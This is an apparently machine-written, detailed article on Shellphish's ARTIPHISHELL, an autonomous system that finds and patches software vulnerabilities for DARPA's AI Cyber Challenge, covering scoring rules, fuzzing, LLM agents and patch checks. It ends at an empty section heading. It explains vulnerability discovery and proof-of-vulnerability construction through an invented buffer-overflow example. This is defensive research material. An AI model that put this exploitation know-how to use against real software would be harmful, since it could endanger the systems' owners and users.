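# ARTIPHISHELL: Shellphish's autonomous system for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

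## From Mechanical Phish to the 2024 semifinal

ARTIPHISHELL is a system that finds and repairs security flaws in software with no human involved. Shellphish, a hacking team with members at UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and Purdue University, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held from 2023 to 2025. ARTIPHISHELL got through the semifinal in August 2024 and finished fifth of seven in the final a year later.

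DARPA calls such a system a cyber reasoning system, meaning a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities in other software without human help. Shellphish had already built one, Mechanical Phish, which took third place in an earlier DARPA contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The older system's abilities and shortcomings help explain much about ARTIPHISHELL.

### One bug and the tools for finding it

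In an invented example, a small C program prints name badges for a conference. Each badge file has to start with the four letters CARD. The fifth byte gives the length of the guest's name, and the program copies that many bytes into a slot in memory with room for 16, without checking that the name fits. A 200-letter name therefore overwrites whatever is next to the slot in memory. An attacker who chooses those letters carefully may be able to take control of the program.

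The least resource-intensive way to look for this bug is fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it malfunction. Fuzzing works well on big programs but struggles to get past checks like the one for CARD. Only one of about 4.3 billion possible four-byte openings passes, so the program will immediately reject almost every file from a fuzzer that starts from random bytes.

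Symbolic execution gets past such a check easily. It treats the bytes of the file as unknowns, follows the program while collecting the condition that each branch imposes, and uses a solver to find bytes that satisfy those conditions. A condition like "the first four bytes must equal CARD" is very easy to solve. But each branch can double the number of paths to follow, so a large program soon has too many to explore.

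Either method needs a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of the software under test. Here it would pass the fuzzer's bytes straight to the badge reader and skip the menus and the printer. Either method also needs a way to detect errors. A 17-letter name may do no visible damage, because the extra byte can land somewhere harmless. Sanitizers are checks compiled into the program that report such errors when they happen, even if the program doesn't crash. An input that reproducibly triggers the flaw through a harness is called a proof of vulnerability. For the badge program, one such input is a file with CARD, the number 200 and 200 letters. The patch is one line that rejects lengths above 16.

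### Mechanical Phish

Giovanni Vigna, a computer science professor at UC Santa Barbara, founded Shellphish in 2005 to play capture the flag with his graduate students at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker convention. In the attack-and-defense form of the game, teams break into each other's programs while protecting their own. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was the same game played without people. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the lab was too busy to apply when DARPA offered funding, and a group of students entered later through the open qualifying round with only a few weeks to spare. Their prototype "crashed more than the binaries it was supposed to crash", but they were still one of seven teams to qualify from more than a hundred, and DARPA gave them $750,000 to build a proper system.

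At the heart of both the prototype and the finished system was a pairing of fuzzing with symbolic execution, which the team named Driller. The fuzzer was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular off-the-shelf tool that records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes, favors inputs that cause new ones, and mutates them further. The symbolic tracer was angr, a framework for analyzing compiled programs that the Santa Barbara lab had written itself. On the badge program the loop would run like this:

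1. AFL tries thousands of files. They all fail the CARD check, so it marks only one or two as interesting.
2. angr replays one of those files and holds every byte at AFL's value, so that the replay follows exactly the path that AFL saw.
3. At the CARD check, angr spots a branch that no input has taken yet. It frees the bytes and asks the solver for a file that goes the other way.
4. The solver produces a file that starts with CARD. AFL takes it, mutates the length byte and soon gets a crash.

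The number of paths stays manageable because angr traces only the inputs that AFL flags as interesting. The team also made every random number in the target constant during fuzzing. Otherwise the same file could take different paths on different runs, and AFL's record of which inputs reach which paths would be unreliable.

In the qualifying round, crashing a program was enough. In the final, an exploit had to either set at least 20 bits of both the processor's instruction pointer and one other register to chosen values, or read four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory. Mechanical Phish had three tools for this. PovFuzzer changed a crashing input one byte at a time to find which bytes ended up in which register, which was quick but handled only simple cases. Rex replayed the crash in angr, represented the contents of all registers and memory as formulas, and used them to try a list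 of standard attack techniques. Colorguard looked for inputs that leaked the secret page without a crash. PovFuzzer and Rex relied on which registers and memory the attacker controlled at the moment of the crash, and none of the three tools had to identify the underlying bug.

Patcherex, the patching part, also worked without analyzing the particular flaw. On the badge program, a 200-letter name would overwrite the return address, a value in memory that tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. Patcherex added code that scrambled this address with a random number on entering a function and unscrambled it on leaving, so that an attacker's value came out as garbage, but it did not add the missing length check. Team Shellphish had planned patches for particular flaws but never fully built them, because it lacked manpower and feared replacing the same program too often.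 Some of its patches were meant mainly to hinder rival teams. One piece of added code hung the emulator QEMU, which rivals might have used to study the patched programs, and also broke the live visualization at the public event.

Other components coordinated these. Shellphish's *The Mechanical Phish*, the documentation that the team published with the code, lists a scheduler (Meister), a component that communicated with the contest's servers (Ambassador), one that chose which exploits and patches to submit (Scriba), workers that carried out the tasks, and a shared database (Farnsworth).

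On August 4, 2016 Mechanical Phish came third and won another $750,000. By the team's account it landed more successful exploits than any other system, and rivals broke into fewer of its programs than into anyone else's. A reader may wonder how that adds up to third place. The team's answer is game strategy, and the scoring rules make this easy to believe. For each program in each round, a team earned

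availability × security × evaluation.

A program's score each round was its availability multiplied by its security and evaluation scores. Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke something. Security was 2 if no rival broke in during that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the team's own exploit beat. So a healthy program that nobody attacked earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round, even for a team with no exploit for it. Submitting a patch took the program down for a round, which set its availability to zero. If nobody was breaking in, the team lost 200 points and gained nothing. If a rival was breaking in every round, the team lost 100 points once and gained 100 in each round afterwards. Leaving a program unpatched was often the best choice, and Team Atlanta, a later rival with many Cyber Grand Challenge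 veterans, recalls that systems which put availability ahead of fixing bugs tended to score higher, since exploits proved far harder to produce than patches.

Bugs in its own code probably lost Mechanical Phish points too. Shellphish's documentation mentions a timing fault that made the system submit too many patches, which the rules penalized. The system also identified 40 exploitable crashes during the final but scheduled work on only 15 exploits, for reasons the team called mysterious. A stray check in the code disabled attacks on every challenge made up of several programs.

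Shellphish then published all of Mechanical Phish, and was the only team to do so with its system at that time. It warned users that the software "might not install without extreme effort".

### What carried over and what had to be new

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. DECREE had no files and only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to its operating system. Competitors received compiled programs without source code. Many on the team thought DECREE was the biggest reason the contest was possible, since it let them work on program analysis without dealing with the complications of a real machine.

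*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls AIxCC a spiritual successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge and lists two large differences: systems now worked on the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, and AI companies supplied large language models, which nobody had in 2016. *SoK* is the main independent study of the contest, though several members of Team Atlanta, which won the final, co-wrote it.

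AIxCC also had no opponents to attack, and a proof of vulnerability only had to set off a sanitizer, so Rex was no longer needed. Patching became much harder, because a patch had to remove the flaw from the source code without breaking anything else. Scrambling return addresses would not have counted. A system now needed root cause analysis, which Mechanical Phish had done without. This means finding the code at fault rather than the place where the program crashed. Java added other kinds of flaws, such as command injection, in which an attacker can run commands without crashing the program by inserting them into text it passes to the operating system.

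The team's members were the clearest link between Mechanical Phish and ARTIPHISHELL. Former Santa Barbara doctoral students had become professors elsewhere and brought their own students into the team: Adam Doupé and Ruoyu "Fish" Wang at Arizona State, and Antonio Bianchi at Purdue. In UC Santa Barbara's *Success in DARPA Cyberdefense Competition Nets Team a Trip to the Finals* (2024), Vigna called ARTIPHISHELL "a natural evolution of Mechanical Phish". In Purdue University's *Shellphish qualifies for AIxCC Final event with $2-million cash award* (2024), Bianchi credited ideas from four other DARPA research programs (CHESS, HACCS, AMP and HARDEN). Both accounts can be right, because the lab kept working during the eight years between the two systems.

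ARTIPHISHELL's design resembles that of Mechanical Phish. Both are large collections of separate parts under a central coordinator, and both pair a fuzzer with a reasoning component to get past obstacles. The team also links one part directly to its earlier work, describing PatcherY, a patch writer in ARTIPHISHELL, as the next-generation Patcherex for source code.

### The 2024 semifinal

DARPA announced AIxCC at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. Teams could enter through an open track or a small-business track. Shellphish was one of seven small-business winners, chosen in March 2024 according to lkmidas (2025), a member of a rival finalist team. Doupé, Wang and their Arizona State colleague Yan Shoshitaishvili had set up a company, the Shellphish Support Syndicate, to back the team. According to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024), the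 March award was worth $1 million and paid for the early work on ARTIPHISHELL by a team of 25.

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) limited each system to three machines without internet access, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. Teams could use language models from the approved providers through a single DARPA gateway, but could not train or tune their own. The organizers took real projects, added a series of code changes and planted at most one flaw per change. They did not reveal the harnesses beforehand.

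To score for the badge bug, a system would first have had to submit the 200-letter file, the name of the sanitizer it expected the file to trigger, and the exact code change that had introduced the bug. If all three were correct, the scoring server issued an identifier for the bug, which the system had to cite when submitting a patch. A system that found the missing check in the source and wrote a correct fix therefore scored nothing if it could not build a file that triggered the sanitizer. Zhang and colleagues count this rule among the semifinal's faults because it held back systems that were good at repairing bugs but weak at finding them.

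The server was also stingy with feedback. It reported whether a patch applied and compiled, and never whether the patch had cured the flaw. Hidden tests settled that. Systems therefore had to judge their own work, and the score punished them for judging badly:

team score = diversity × accuracy × *f*(discovery points, repair points)

The diversity multiplier ran from 1 to 2 and rewarded range across classes of flaw:

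diversity = 1 + log(1 + classes found) / (2 log(1 + all classes)) + log(1 + classes patched) / (2 log(1 + all classes))

Finding and patching flaws in one of the seven classes gives 1.33, and doing so in all seven gives 2. The logarithm makes the first few classes worth far more than the last few. The accuracy multiplier began at 1 and fell along an S-shaped curve as mistakes increased. Duplicates counted as mistakes, so a system that submitted a 200-letter badge and then a 201-letter badge would have been penalized for the second. A second patch for the same flaw also counted against it. Within *f*, repair counted for more than discovery, by roughly three to one according to Trail of Bits (2024), a security company with its own system in the contest.

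UC Santa Barbara and Zhang et al. both report a field of 42 teams. DARPA (2024) reports receiving "nearly 40" systems, so presumably a few teams never submitted one. The targets were the Linux kernel, the automation server Jenkins, the web server nginx, the database SQLite3 and the document parser Apache Tika. Together the systems found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15, 11 in C and four in Java. They also found one bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted.

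At DEF CON in August 2024, Shellphish was one of seven teams to win $2 million and a place in the final, on condition that they later release their systems as open source. Its universities highlighted that ARTIPHISHELL was the only system to patch a particular flaw in nginx. This claim comes from the team's own side and concerns a single flaw, but it is still notable because all the teams together patched only 15. Shellphish's rank among the seven is unclear. AIxCC's semifinal dashboard lists the finalists alphabetically and without scores, and Trail of Bits wrote that it did not know the exact final scores either. Reaching the top seven required at least two flaws from at least two classes, a low threshold that gives little indication of how well any one team did.

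AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* has separate releases of ARTIPHISHELL for the semifinal and the final. Shellphish's *PatcherY* (2025) gives the clearest view of how the semifinal version patched bugs. The team published the repository in September 2025, so some of the code may be newer than the semifinal, but the sample logs in its instructions date from June and July 2024, the weeks around the semifinal deadline. PatcherY took in the crashing inputs, the sanitizer's message, an index of the program's functions and the suspect code change. It then prompted a language model for a fix, using OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

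One log concerns a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that resembles the badge bug, in that the kernel copies an encryption key without properly checking its length. The model proposed a length check 17 seconds after getting the prompt, and the patched kernel code compiled about 17 seconds later. The run was the first of up to ten attempts, and Shellphish allowed around ten minutes for all the checks. When several patches passed, PatcherY ranked them. The ranking mattered under the semifinal's rules because a team that sent a weak patch first could replace it only by accepting a lower accuracy multiplier.

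### The tasks for the final

For the final, DARPA dropped the rule that each patch had to fix a vulnerability the system had found itself. The organizers would instead test every patch against all the teams' proofs of vulnerability. Teams would also run their systems on cloud machines they set up themselves. DARPA (2025) scheduled three unscored exhibition rounds before the scored one, which gave teams a chance to find failures early.

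Zhang and colleagues describe four tasks. In a full scan, a system searches a whole codebase for flaws. In a delta scan, it receives one code change, such as the update that first put names on the badges, and searches the effects of that change. In SARIF review, it judges whether a warning from a static-analysis tool is true or false, such as a report of a possible overflow in the badge reader. Static-analysis tools examine code without running it and raise many false alarms, and SARIF is the standard file format for their warnings. Bundling means submitting a statement that a particular proof, patch and SARIF report all concern the same flaw.

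A patch could earn up to 6 points, a proof of vulnerability up to 2, and a SARIF verdict up to 1. Each submission's value fell over time, to half for one made at the last minute. An accuracy multiplier again reduced scores for bad submissions, but a system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its score on that challenge. A correct bundle could add up to 7 points, but bundles were riskier because a single wrong link turned the reward into a penalty of up to the same size.

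## How the 2025 system finds vulnerabilities

The version of ARTIPHISHELL that entered the final looks for flaws by running a large fuzzing operation while language models pick out suspicious code and write inputs to attack it. The two methods share their results.

### The platform and the agents

Shellphish wrote its own platform, which launches the system's components when there is work for them and passes results from one to the next, roughly as the scheduler and shared database did in Mechanical Phish. Some components are conventional tools. Others contain LLM agents, which are large language models that repeatedly call tools, read the results and choose the next step. The team also wrote its own library for building agents. It sends requests through LiteLLM, an open-source package that provides a single interface to many companies' models, so switching a component from an Anthropic model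 to an OpenAI model takes little new code.

Zhang and colleagues count 53 components and credit Shellphish with the broadest range of techniques in the final. UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025) reports "more than sixty AI agents". Neither source breaks down its count, but the two probably measure different things, since a component can contain several agents (the patching side has separate triage, programmer and critic roles) or, like a fuzzer, none.

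By contrast, another finalist, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, wrote its 23 strategies as separate Python scripts with few dependencies, so a fault in one script is unlikely to spread. Shellphish accepted a more interdependent system so that its parts could build on each other's results.

### Better inputs for the fuzzers

The organizers based the final's tasks on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, so nearly all came with ready-made harnesses. Some projects had a single harness, and one had 55. Each harness takes its own kind of input, and a fuzzer that starts from the wrong kind wastes hours.

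Before the contest, Shellphish collected starting inputs, or seeds, from GitHub and from ClusterFuzz, the infrastructure behind OSS-Fuzz. ARTIPHISHELL matches these seeds to harnesses by name and input format. For example, a harness with "badge" in its name would get old badge files.

Agents make further seeds by reading the harness, working out the format and writing Python scripts that produce input files. A script suits this job better than raw bytes because the fifth byte of a well-formed badge file matches the length of the name, and a script can work out that byte for any name. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) describes a similar method for formats such as TIFF images, MP4 audio and PDF files. In that method, a model writes and revises the scripts, and AFL++, a successor to the AFL fuzzer in Mechanical Phish, mutates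 the files they produce. One script can produce any number of files, so the model runs only when the fuzzer needs it, which keeps costs down.

When the fuzzers get stuck, a model picks which blocked branches to work on, and an agent writes a script to get past them. In Mechanical Phish, angr did this by symbolic execution. Zhang and colleagues list no symbolic execution in ARTIPHISHELL's search for flaws, which is surprising because the same team created Driller. The only finalist they list it for is Team Atlanta, whose *ATLANTIS* (2025) names it as one of the winning system's main techniques.

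Shellphish gave up some certainty here, because a solver returns only answers that satisfy the conditions it has collected, whereas a model can be wrong. But a model can read the source code and recognize that the program expects, for example, compressed or URL-encoded data. Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists got past such obstacles where ordinary fuzzing failed, which they credit mostly to the models. Every finalist failed on two flaws in the data-transfer tool curl that required cryptographic computations to reach. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to hallucinate the results.

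For structured formats, models write grammars for Nautilus, a fuzzer that builds inputs from rules. For example, a fuzzer that flips bytes in the database query `SELECT name FROM guests WHERE id = 7` will mostly produce misspelled queries, which the database rejects immediately. With a grammar, Nautilus can replace the 7 with a whole second query and still produce a valid query.

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a rival's "best guess" from podcast interviews before the code was public, calls this part Grammar Guy. It describes a loop in which a model writes a grammar, the system finds code that the resulting inputs did not reach, and the model extends the grammar. Trail of Bits also believed that Grammar Guy used a sizable part of Shellphish's budget for language models. That is hard to reconcile with figures from Zhang and colleagues, which show that Shellphish spent about $2,900 of the $50,000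 available for models, against $54,900 of its $85,000 for cloud computing. Grammar Guy may still have accounted for much of the $2,900.

For C projects, Shellphish ran AFL++ alongside the standard OSS-Fuzz setup and had the fuzzers share interesting inputs. It also gave them dictionaries, which are lists of strings worth inserting into a file. AFL++ can collect these strings during compilation by noting the constants that a program compares its input with. CodeQL, a tool for running queries over source code, supplied more. The badge program's dictionary would contain CARD, which should let the fuzzer get past the opening check quickly without a solver or a language model.

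For Java projects, the team added no fuzzer of its own but loosened the sanitizers, a change that Zhang and colleagues do not describe in detail. For flaws such as command injection, a strict sanitizer may raise an alarm only if the attacker's text has exactly the right form. A looser one presumably also reports near misses, which the rest of the system can then work from. A finished proof would still have had to trigger the organizers' own sanitizer.

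### Annotations that expose a program's state

ARTIPHISHELL was the only finalist to have a language model add IJON annotations to the program under test. These are short lines of code that expose the program's internal state to the fuzzer. When Cornelius Aschermann and colleagues introduced IJON in 2020, human experts had to write the annotations by hand.

An invented addition to the badge program shows why they can help. The developers have fixed the length check, so names now have at most 16 bytes, and want to give each badge a background color. To choose the color, the program starts from 2,040, adds the value of the name's first byte (0 to 255), subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. It uses the result as a position in a table of 4,000 colors, numbered 0 to 3,999. But the result can be as high as 2,040 + 8 × 255 = 4,080, so some names make the program read past the end of the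 table. Only about one in 500 quintillion random 16-byte names does this.

Code coverage gives the fuzzer no guidance here. All 16-byte names take the same path through the code, so AFL++ has no reason to prefer a file that reaches position 3,900 over one that reaches 12. The annotation IJON_MAX(position) changes this by making the fuzzer keep any file that sets a new record for that value:

1. A starting file gives position 2,100.
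2. The fuzzer changes one byte, and the position rises to 2,230. No new code has run, but the value is a record, so the fuzzer keeps the file.
3. The fuzzer mutates the new file until it beats the record again. Each step takes one lucky change, where blind search needs all 16 bytes to be nearly right at once.
4. Eventually the position passes 3,999, and the sanitizer reports a read outside the table.

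Other annotations reward low values, values not seen before, or a shrinking distance between two strings. With annotations written by human experts, IJON found ten flaws that leading fuzzers had missed in Cyber Grand Challenge programs.

*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has models write the annotations. At least five of the paper's nine authors worked on ARTIPHISHELL, including Wil Gibbs, who co-led the AIxCC team according to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*. The published version may differ from the one that ran in the final.

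AIJon starts from a list of places to annotate, which can come from a static-analysis tool or a code change. For each place, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gets the function's source code and a cheat sheet of IJON commands, and proposes annotations. A second OpenAI model, o3, reviews them and removes redundant or faulty ones. Automatic checks then delete any annotation that calls a function, because the call might change how the program behaves. If the annotated program fails to compile, AIJon sends the error message back to a model, for up to ten attempts. Finally, AIJon fuzzes the annotated program with one fuzzer while plain AFL++ fuzzes the same target, and the two exchange interesting inputs.

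Vadayath and colleagues tested AIJon on Magma, a benchmark that puts flaws modeled on real ones into C and C++ projects. Over ten 24-hour runs per target, AIJon triggered 34 flaws, while AFL++ with the same number of processor cores triggered 38. AIJon was faster than AFL++ on 16 flaws and slower on 18.

Annotations that the researchers wrote by hand led to 37 flaws and a similar mix of gains and losses, so the models' annotations were not obviously the problem. A better explanation is that annotations compete for the fuzzer's time, even after they have served their purpose. In one experiment with hand-written annotations, the fuzzer triggered a flaw in the image library LibTIFF after reaching it about 4 million times. By the end of the day it had reached the same spot almost 64 million times, which took time from everything else. When the researchers annotated only one flaw per copy of the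 database SQLite, the model-written annotations exposed two more flaws, but only in a minority of runs, so luck may explain them.

The test also gave AIJon an advantage because the researchers told it exactly where the flaws were, which ARTIPHISHELL had to guess in the contest. IJON annotations are probably very useful for a few programs like the color table, but Shellphish may not have gained much from being the only finalist to use them.

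### From suspicious code to a proof

The language-model side starts with a list of candidate flaws. Models, CodeQL and Semgrep (another static-analysis tool) each flag code that looks dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also list a signal called entropy but don't explain it. Any SARIF report from the organizers adds another candidate.

Many of these will be false alarms, so a weighted vote ranks them. The study does not give the weights. If, for example, a flag from a model counts for 3 points, one from CodeQL for 2 and one from Semgrep for 1, a copying routine that all three flag gets 6 points and ranks above a menu function that only Semgrep flags, which gets 1. Voting helps because tools with different weaknesses are less likely to make the same mistake. Trail of Bits skipped this step and let its proof-writing agent decide where to look. This makes the system simpler but gives the agent less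 information.

ARTIPHISHELL then tries to prove that the candidates are real vulnerabilities. It first looks for an input that reaches the suspect code, then for one that triggers the flaw there. The part of the system that writes these proofs can use the source code, program logs and the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software weaknesses. It also gets call paths, the chains of function calls that lead from the harness to the suspect code.

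For the original badge bug, the call path would run from the harness through the header check to the copying routine. The agent writes a Python script that produces a badge file, runs the program on it and looks at the coverage. If execution stopped at the header check, the script probably got the opening letters wrong, and the agent corrects them. The second stage begins once a file reaches the copying routine. A debugger can pause the program there and show that the slot holds 16 bytes and that the file's length byte is 12. The agent changes the length to 200 and adds enough letters to the name, and the sanitizer reports an overflow.

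The split makes failures easier to diagnose. A file that causes no crash may never have reached the faulty line, or may have reached it with harmless values, and these problems need different corrections. Team Atlanta and Theori divided the work the same way.

### How the two sides help each other

Theori relied more heavily on models. Theori (2025) describes its system, RoboDuck, as the only one in the contest with a complete pipeline for writing proofs without fuzzing. ARTIPHISHELL's agents can also write proofs directly, and their failed attempts can serve as seeds for fuzzing. Suppose an agent writes a badge file that passes the header check but has a name too short to trigger the bug. The file is still a good seed because AFL++ has to change little more than the length byte.

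The fuzzers also help the agents. Coverage data shows which parts of the program no input has reached, and so where agents are most needed. If a fuzzer has already reached the suspect code without triggering the flaw, an agent can take that input and go straight to the second stage. This closely resembles the Driller loop from 2016, with a language model in place of the solver.

In a delta scan, the system concentrates on the code change and the code connected to it, which greatly reduces the work. The network analyzer Wireshark has about 4.9 million lines of code, but the changes containing its planted flaws in delta scans were only 354 to 714 lines. The connected code still matters because a harmless-looking change can send new data to an old function that cannot handle it. Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with a plain parallel fuzzer and found 22 planted flaws that at least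 one finalist proved and the fuzzer missed. Fifteen of them were in delta scans, which suggests that models do much better when given a rough location to search.

When an input triggers a sanitizer, ARTIPHISHELL checks whether it already has a proof of the same flaw, without using a language model. It submits new proofs as soon as it can. Duplicates no longer counted as mistakes in the final, so the team had little reason to wait.

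## How it writes, checks and submits patches

ARTIPHISHELL starts work on a patch once it has a proof of vulnerability. It works out which code is at fault, gets fixes from two separate patchers, tests them, and waits at least an hour before submitting any. Unlike three other finalists, it never tried to patch flaws that it could not trigger, so Trail of Bits counted Shellphish among the final's "conservative" teams.

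### Finding the code at fault

The first step is root cause analysis. Suppose the badge program has separate copying routines for guest and staff badges, and both copy the number of letters given by the header reader. A guest file with a 200-letter name triggers the sanitizer in the guest routine. A length check in that routine would stop this crash, but a staff file with a long name would still cause an overflow. The root cause is that the header reader accepts any length, so a check there would protect both routines.

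ARTIPHISHELL looks for such mistakes in two ways. An LLM agent searches the source code and runs the program in a debugger. Zhang and colleagues describe the second method, which uses no language model, as a weighted vote that ranks suspect code, much like the vote that ranks candidate flaws before there is any proof. The evidence used in the vote includes stack traces (the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash), warnings from CodeQL and Semgrep, and conditions observed during fuzzing.

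The system also follows a method called AURORA, which statistically compares runs that crash with runs that don't. On the badge program, it might compare 100 crashing files with 100 harmless ones. Names starting with A would appear in both groups, so the first letter wouldn't help locate the bug. But the header reader would return a length above 16 for every crashing file and for none of the others. This suggests that the bug is in the header reader, even though the crash happens elsewhere.

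The study does not give the weights in ARTIPHISHELL's vote, but a later patcher called Kumushi shows how such a ranking can work. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe it. Their co-authors include Doupé, Ruoyu Wang and Shoshitaishvili from Shellphish. One of the paper's examples is a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released. A function that was active at the crash scores 0.85. A function that helped allocate or release the memory scores at most 0.95, however much evidence of this kind there is. For a function with both kinds of evidence, Kumushi combines the scores:

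1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.9925

The cap stops Kumushi from counting the same fact twice, because the allocation and release records describe the same piece of memory. The 20 highest-ranked functions then go to the model that writes the patch.

### Two patchers

ARTIPHISHELL's agentic patcher has three roles: triage, programmer and critic. On the badge bug, triage would presumably identify the missing check, the programmer would write it, and the critic would object if the new check also rejected valid 16-letter names. The patcher can look up more code as it works and gets feedback when a patch fails. Shellphish used both Claude and GPT models and varied their temperature, which controls how much a model's answers differ between attempts.

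The other patcher relies much less on the model. Program analysis selects the relevant code, and the model writes a fix from a single prompt. This patcher is probably based on Shellphish's similar, earlier PatcherY. A one-shot patcher is cheap to run and predictable, but it is unlikely to work if the analysis picks the wrong code. An agent can search for the right code itself, though it may search in the wrong places.

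ARTIPHISHELL collects all the candidate patches and chooses among them later, whereas Team Atlanta had eight patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) provides some evidence for choosing later. It tested ten set-ups of general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the 63 planted flaws from the final. When a model chose among patches from several agents, the result was at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were usually enough.

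### Five checks

Each candidate patch goes through five checks:

1. The patched program has to build. ARTIPHISHELL keeps the results of earlier builds so that this goes faster.
2. The system runs up to 20 proofs of the same flaw, and none of them may still work.
3. The project's own tests have to pass.
4. A language model judges whether the patch is superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects.
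5. The system fuzzes the patched program for five minutes to look for new crashes.

If the 20 proofs include a staff badge, the second check rejects a patch that protects only guest badges. If they don't, the fuzzer may still produce a staff badge.

The only other finalist to fuzz patched programs was All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which did it for 25 seconds and only for patches without a proof. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that this check is worth having. They ran several patchers on 178 flaws in C and C++ projects, then fuzzed the patched programs for 12 hours. Codex produced 174 patches that built, stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. Fuzzing broke 21 of these and 23 of Kumushi's 175, though five minutes of fuzzing would presumably catch fewer.

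Fuzzing also misses many bad patches. Human reviewers judged that 34 of Codex's 153 surviving patches, and 23 of Kumushi's 152, treated only a symptom. In its own tests, Team Atlanta found 145 incorrect patches that passed every automatic check. The most common fault was a change to the program's normal behavior, which a sanitizer would not detect. Another was suppressing the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer instead of fixing an off-by-one error in its size calculation.

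ARTIPHISHELL's fourth check is meant to catch faults like these, but a model that writes bad patches can also approve them. ARTIPHISHELL still had the most accurate patches in the final, which Zhang and colleagues credit partly to its strict filtering.

### Choosing patches and waiting an hour

One patch can fix several crashes. Suppose a guest file and a staff file both cause overflows, and ARTIPHISHELL treats them as separate flaws because the crashes happen in different routines. It may produce one patch for the guest routine, one for the staff routine and one for the header reader, even though the header reader patch alone stops both crashes. ARTIPHISHELL therefore calculates the smallest set of patches that stops all its known proofs, and recalculates it from scratch whenever it finds a new proof. It favors patches that stop more proofs, and holds patches for at least 60 minutes in case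 it finds a better set.

Trail of Bits also recalculated its set of patches from scratch but submitted immediately. Team Atlanta submitted immediately too, and looked for new patches only for proofs that its earlier ones did not cover. Recalculating everything gives a better set, but the new set may replace a patch already submitted, making the old one surplus. Shellphish therefore delayed submission.

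The scoring rules put a price on both waiting and surplus patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, a patch that passed all the organizers' tests earned

6 × τ, where τ = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time).

The total time was six hours for a delta scan and 12 for a full scan. A proof earned 2 × τ, and a bundle of one proof and one patch earned half their combined points. The organizers then multiplied the score for the whole challenge by

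1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. They picked the smallest set of patches that fixed all the flaws and counted any others as inaccurate. A patch that fixed a flaw but failed the project's tests earned nothing, but did not reduce *r*.

The following example of these formulas is invented and does not come from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a delta scan has one flaw. A system that immediately submits a correct proof, patch and bundle earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. If it holds the patch for an hour, the patch earns 5.5 points and the bundle 3.75, so the system loses 0.75 points. If it instead submits everything immediately but adds one surplus patch, three of its four submissions are accurate. The multiplier is then 1 − 0.25⁴, or about 0.996, so the system loses about 0.05 points.

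Waiting an hour to avoid one surplus patch is not worthwhile, because the wait loses about 16 times as many points as the patch would. But the penalty grows quickly. Two surplus patches lose 0.31 points, three lose 0.75 (the same as the wait) and six lose 2.37. In a full scan, an hour's wait loses only half as many points, so waiting is already worthwhile at three surplus patches.

The calculation leaves out other benefits of waiting. Only the last patch for each flaw counted, so a system that submitted at once and replaced its patch three hours later would be scored for a three-hour delay. It would get 9.75 points, while a system that waited an hour and got the patch right the first time would get 11.25.

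The delay also allows time for new proofs to show that a patch is wrong. A patch that failed against any team's proof of the flaw lost its 6 points and the 4 for the bundle. If the extra hour lets the system correct one patch in 13 that would otherwise have failed, it makes up for the points lost by waiting. This seems a better reason for the delay than avoiding duplicates, though it depends on how many new proofs arrive within the hour.

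### SARIF reports and bundles

ARTIPHISHELL reviews SARIF reports with a language model alone. It first checks that the file and function in the report exist. The model then gets the warning and its location, looks up whatever code it needs, and decides whether the warning is true. This decision does not depend on whether ARTIPHISHELL already has a proof of the same flaw.

Relying on proofs to judge reports has drawbacks, though ignoring them seems wasteful. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only when it matched one of their proofs, so they could not reject a false one. Team Atlanta also matched proofs to two false reports by mistake. ARTIPHISHELL used a model instead, so it could answer all 13 reports in the final, and it got nine right. 42-b3yond-6ug also used a model but checked its proofs when the model was unsure, and got ten right. Answering every report made sense under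 the scoring rules because a wrong verdict lowered the score about as little as a surplus patch did.

Bundles needed almost no extra work because each patch starts from a proof and is already linked to it. ARTIPHISHELL submitted seven bundles in the final, each pairing a proof with a patch, and all seven were correct.

ARTIPHISHELL left SARIF reports out of its bundles, which was probably sensible. Adding a report could have raised a bundle's score from 4 points to 7, but a wrong link could have lowered it to −7. A system should therefore add a report only if it is at least 79 percent sure of the link. ARTIPHISHELL's verdicts on the reports themselves were right 69 percent of the time, though judging a report is a different task from linking it to a flaw.

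### Specialized patchers and general coding agents

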